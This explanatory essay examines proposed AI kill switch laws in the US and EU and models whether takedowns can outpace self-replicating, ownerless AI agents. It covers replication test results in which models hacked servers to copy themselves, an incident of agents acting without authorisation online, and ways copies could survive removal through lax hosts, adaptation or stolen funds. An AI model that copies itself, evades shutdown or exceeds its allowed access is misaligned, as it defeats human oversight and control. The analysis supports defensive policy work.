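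On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

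Paul's example seems to put the duty on the wrong person. If the model's developer has to install the switch, a doctor who uses the model has nothing to build, though the doctor could still lose access to it. Paul made a better point about procedure when he told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

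Kennedy's bill would change little for Agent B, because model companies can already close its account and the bill wouldn't make them do so. DW, a German broadcaster, makes the related criticism of Lieu's bill that even with government orders, a kill switch relies on the cooperation of companies that want to make a profit. Fines of $20 million a day would make that cooperation more likely, but officials would still need the company's engineers to carry out the order.

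### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves the system in a safe state. National authorities can also order the provider of a system that presents a risk to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within 15 working days at most.

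The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind behind most agents. A company that refuses may face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, equal to 15 days of fines at the maximum US rate.

The EU powers can be used before an incident occurs, so they could prevent harm that Lieu's bill would address only afterwards. But they treat AI as a product that a company can fix or take off the market, and they are poorly suited to stopping one customer's agent quickly. Agent B probably wouldn't count as high-risk unless it did something like screening job applicants. A recall would also fail against Agent D because it has no reason to return its copy.

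### Where the bills stand

Neither kill switch bill had become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Who decides to stop a system | When the government can act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or Homeland Security by order | After a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | It has no shutdown power | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate; Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September |
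| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a company's AI development | When there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House in July |
| EU AI Act | The provider or user, a national authority or the Commission | When a system presents a risk or breaks the rules | Law |

The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on AI safety, would let the government act before a disaster, according to WLRN. That solves one problem with Lieu's bill, but the evidence would be harder to judge because officials would have to predict the harm. The Stop Rogue AI Act would set standards for controlling agents but would not give the government a comparable shutdown power.

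Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A vote that soon looks unlikely. Lieu's bill hasn't left its committee, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill doesn't pass, Lieu can reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

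President Trump has been hostile to new AI regulation. On 14 September, he dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Giella reports that before the midterm elections, Trump also threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. But his administration imposed the June controls, and that month he signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. The White House has so far preferred voluntary cooperation and its existing powers to new duties set by Congress.

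Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so with 56 Democrats this one would need at least four Republicans. Moran, a Republican, co-sponsors the bill, but Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects interest from both parties to create openings for AI laws, but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

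## Whether takedown can outpace copying

None of the proposed kill switch laws would reach Agent D, the group of ownerless copies. Getting rid of it would mean removing copies while the rest kept making more. Under Qu and colleagues' persistence condition, the copies last on average if new ones start faster than existing ones disappear. But a small group can die out by chance even when the averages favour it, and a model that biologists use for small populations gives the probability that it will.

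### The odds for a small group

Suppose each copy starts a new working copy at an average rate of $s$ per day, and hosts remove each copy at an average rate of $t$ per day. Let $q$ be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either the host removes the copy before it has made another, which has probability $t/(s+t)$, or it makes another before that happens. In the second case there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability $q^2$. So

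$$q = \frac{t}{s+t} + \frac{s}{s+t}\,q^2$$

This equation has two solutions, $q = 1$ and $q = t/s$. If $s$ is no greater than $t$, the line is certain to die out. If $s$ is greater, one copy's line dies out with probability $t/s$, and $n$ copies that succeed or fail independently all die out with probability

$$\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^n$$

In an invented example, a copy of Agent D tries to set up another copy 0.5 times a day and lasts four days on average, so $t$ is 0.25. If identity and payment checks reject 60% of its attempts, $s$ is 0.2 and the copies are certain to die out. If the checks reject only 40%, $s$ is 0.3 and a group of five copies has about a 40% chance of dying out. If the group survives, it doubles in size roughly every two weeks.

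Even when extinction is certain, it can take weeks. If 60% of attempts are rejected, five copies have about a 24% chance of leaving at least one survivor after 30 days, and a 5% chance after 60. A fraudulent agent could find many victims in that time.

### How checks, costs and speed change the odds

In this example, the checks need to reject half of all attempts. If they reject only 45%, the five copies still have a 38% chance of surviving, but at 55% the copies eventually die out. An imperfect identity check can therefore be enough, provided the other numbers don't change.

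Cost also limits copying, because a copy can't start another until it has the money. Suppose each copy has $9 a day left after its own bills and a new one costs $30 to start, so each can afford 0.3 new copies a day. If hosts add a $10 fee, that falls to 0.225. The line then dies out if takedowns remove more than 22.5% of copies a day, even if no one checks identities.

Real costs look much worse for the agent. If every new copy needed a day's rent on the eight-chip server described earlier, at $384, each existing copy would need a surplus of $115 a day to start 0.3 new copies a day. None of the agents in the Bottleneck Labs or Andon Labs trials made a surplus. An honest Agent D would therefore rarely copy itself at present, though one that stole its computing would not need the surplus.

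Faster takedown helps most if it shortens the slowest step, which may be noticing the agent. Suppose the four days consist of three before anyone notices a copy and one before the host removes it. Halving the host's response time cuts the average life only to 3.5 days, and the copies can still outrun removal. Halving the time to notice cuts it to 2.5 days, which is short enough for removal to keep up. Removal can be quick once people know what to look for and control every machine the agent is using. When agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised action on the live internet in July 2026, staff contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

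| Invented case | New copies per day ($s$) | Removals per day ($t$) | Chance that five copies die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks reject 40%, copies last four days | 0.30 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Checks reject 60% | 0.20 | 0.25 | Certain |
| A new copy costs a third more | 0.225 | 0.25 | Certain |
| Hosts respond in half a day instead of one | 0.30 | 0.29 | 78% |
| Hosts notice in 1.5 days instead of three | 0.30 | 0.40 | Certain |
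| Checks reject 60%, but copies last eight days | 0.20 | 0.125 | 10% |

The last row shows that slow takedown can undo a good identity check. The number of copies at the start also matters. At the rates in the top row, an agent that starts as a single copy dies out 83% of the time, but a group of 20 dies out only about 3% of the time, so it is worth acting on the first report even if the agent seems harmless.

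### Copies that depend on the same thing

The formula assumes that hosts find and remove copies independently, which often overstates the agent's chance of survival. If all the copies buy model access through one account, the model company can stop them all by closing it. Suppose the company finds and closes such accounts at a constant rate, after 30 days on average, and the copies can't open another. Their chance of lasting 90 days is then at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, however fast they copy themselves.

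This weakness is greatest in the agents that copy most easily. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* points out that an agent built with a framework like OpenClaw consists of a few text files plus an external model that it calls. The files are far easier to copy than a model, but each new copy still needs someone to supply the model. An agent that carries its own open-weight model avoids that dependence, but every copy needs a powerful machine.

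Shared and separate wallets involve a similar tradeoff. If copies share a wallet, the developer or a stablecoin issuer can stop them all at once. Separate wallets remove that single point of control, but a copy that earns too little can't draw on the others' earnings.

Cutting off a dependency that the copies share requires knowing what it is. Searching a suspended copy's files for its model account, wallet and other hosts might therefore do more to stop Agent D than removing that copy an hour sooner.

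### Lax hosts and adaptation

Other assumptions in the model underestimate the agent's ability to survive takedowns. The model assumes every copy is equally likely to be removed, but some hosts answer complaints the same day and others barely read them.

Suppose half of Agent D's copies are on strict hosts, where they last two days on average, and half are on lax hosts, where they last 20. At first, the average removal rate is about 0.28 per copy per day. If the agent makes no new copies, about 3% of those on strict hosts and 70% of those on lax hosts remain after a week. The average removal rate has then fallen to about 0.07 because nearly all the surviving copies are on lax hosts, even though none has moved or learned anything.

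A government that judged its progress by the first week would be badly misled. If each copy starts 0.2 new ones a day and half of them land on lax hosts, each copy on a lax host adds 0.1 copies a day on lax hosts, while copies there are removed at a rate of 0.05 a day. The agent can therefore survive, even though the average removal rate at the start was higher than its copying rate. Its survival depends on how long copies last at the most tolerant hosts that have room for them.

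Lax hosts still depend on other companies. In November 2008, two network operators disconnected McColo, a Californian host that many spammers used, and the volume of spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once. By the following spring, spam was back near its old level because the spammers had found other hosts. Agent D might take longer to recover from a similar loss, since it needs servers with powerful chips and few lax hosts are likely to have many such servers.

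An agent that can change its methods may also learn which hosts to prefer. This doesn't require planning, because copies that happen to choose tolerant hosts will leave more descendants. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can reproduce with variations, improve through selection and adapt to narrow niches. But selection also favoured fewer mutations, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutations to zero and perhaps stop evolving. Hintze also thinks that, for technical and economic reasons, large models can't yet feasibly reproduce by teaching their offspring. Agent D doesn't need to teach offspring because it can copy its existing model unchanged. The more immediate concern is therefore an agent that rewrites its own instructions after a ban.

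### What replication tests have found

AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tested the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests, in four groups: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

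These scores are weak evidence of whether an agent could complete the whole process. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Some RepliBench results also allow repeated attempts, which a real host might prevent by banning the agent after one failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but a 7% chance of success on each try is enough to reach that threshold.

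Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the full sequence. Each model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and leave a working copy of a model there. The scores, which leave out runs where the model refused, rose steeply within a year:

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
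| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These closed models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of its runs, as often as GPT-5.4. A larger Qwen model's success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% when a copy attacked a second, and 6% on a third.

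A low success rate doesn't guarantee a low copying rate, because software can keep trying. If each attempt took an hour and 6% worked, each copy would start about 1.4 more a day, nearly five times the rate in the invented example. That assumes an endless supply of equally vulnerable servers. Air and colleagues supplied the servers in their test, each with one easy flaw and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a monitored company network.

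A University of Toronto experiment with an AI worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) had similar limits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in the newsletter *Import AI*. The worm found about 80% of the weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those it found, and then copied itself 88% of the time using ready-made tools, for an overall success rate of about 37%.

The newest tests used much smaller models and much cheaper machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. One small model got a language model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models, starting with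 the open-weight GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

They also estimate that such a replicator might take days to double in number. If it doubled every five days without removals, $s$ would be about 0.14, and people would need to remove each copy within about a week on average for removals to outpace copying. That would be slow for a cloud company but very fast for the owner of a television box, who may never find out that anything is wrong. With a television box, there is also no host to complain to.

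Security experts disagreed about how worried to be. In Geo.tv's *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the scenario was worth considering after recent incidents, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin is right that running a small model on a cheap television is far from a crisis. But the forecast was for the end of 2026, so new tests should soon show whether it was exaggerated.

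Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. Their review covers systems up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured. But their criticism that no study closely matched real-world conditions still applies. For the most dangerous abilities, it may be impossible to run a realistic study without creating the danger.

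Nearly all these tests measure copying but not removal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer to testing one against the other. In its test, agents must keep a service running while an automatic process periodically shuts down parts of it. This can show whether an agent replaces lost copies without being told to, but the agent works inside someone else's system, so it doesn't have to find and pay for a new host.

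The large AI companies have given replication less weight in deciding what to release. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed replication from the abilities that trigger one level of its safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. For open-weight models in particular, a test before release is the last chance to act on the result.

### The takedown and return of Emotet

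Criminal software gives some idea of what happens when people fight back. Emotet was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. It spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines. The US Department of Justice estimated that it had infected more than 1.6 million computers in roughly the nine months before January 2021.

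In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of the servers that sent instructions to the Emotet malware. The 1.6 million infected computers all depended on a few hundred servers, so police didn't have to visit each computer. In April, an update that German police had sent through those servers removed the malware from the infected computers.

Emotet returned in November 2021. People who still had the code used another botnet, TrickBot, to install it on new machines, and by March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected computers. The takedown had still kept Emotet down for ten months, and the revived botnet appears to have been much smaller, at least at first.

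The birth-and-death model is too optimistic in assuming that a line that reaches zero copies stays there. Emotet's return shows that anyone who keeps the files can start a new line. Agent D has no operators to arrest, but a stranger with an old copy could restart it, much as a deposit can revive one of Hu and Fangting's bankrupt agents. Investigators would need to keep watching for it long after the last known copy was gone.

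It would be much harder for an AI agent to spread as widely as Emotet did, because it needs far more computing. Emotet's main program took up less than a megabyte and could run unnoticed on an office computer. O'Reilly estimates that an AI model would have to move about 100 gigabytes of data each time it copied itself, at least 100,000 times as much. That would take more than two hours over a 100-megabit connection, and a company that monitored its network would almost certainly notice. Most of Emotet's victims also had no chip that could run such a model at a useful speed.

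The small models that Zhou and Freeman tested would weaken this protection, but not remove it. A model that fits on a television box is slower and less capable, so it would probably be worse at earning money, finding new machines and avoiding removal.

### Can controls prevent such agents, or only make them rarer?

Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents, because no single institution controls all their hosts and money. One company or government therefore probably can't stop such an agent alone, but many companies that each remove a few copies might still eliminate it.

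If removal is faster than copying everywhere the agent can go, every line eventually dies out. Qu and colleagues are still right in the sense that people can release new ones. Suppose somebody releases a new copy at an average rate of $r$ per day. When $t$ is greater than $s$, the average number running at any time settles at

$$\frac{r}{t-s}$$

With one release every ten days, $s$ at 0.2 and $t$ at 0.25, the result is two copies. Doubling the gap between the removal and copying rates would reduce this to one, but no finite increase in the gap would reduce it to zero while the releases continue.

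Below the threshold, the number of copies depends on how often people release them, much as a country with high vaccination rates has measles cases only when travellers bring them in. Above it, the copies can keep multiplying until they run out of hosts, money or customers. A small improvement in checks or takedown can therefore have a large effect if it moves an agent below the threshold.

Theft could push agents back above the threshold. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has examined how far rogue agents might grow. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's researchers thought that capturing 5% of the money criminals make from fraudulent business emails could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that authorities would struggle to find hidden clusters of chips. The fraud income could pay for a very large group of agents, since renting 10,000 advanced chips at $2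 an hour each costs about $175 million a year. But agents would have to take a large share of the market from experienced criminals, and METR's researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would ever reach that size.

Qu and colleagues add that a few such agents could matter a great deal, as early botnets did. If nobody can remove the last copies, Hu and Fangting expect people to treat them like invasive species and contain them by freezing their tokens and refusing them services. They also imagine bounties for capturing ownerless agents, which would speed up removal. But some people might defend these agents as a kind of digital wildlife, and perhaps keep copies running at home.
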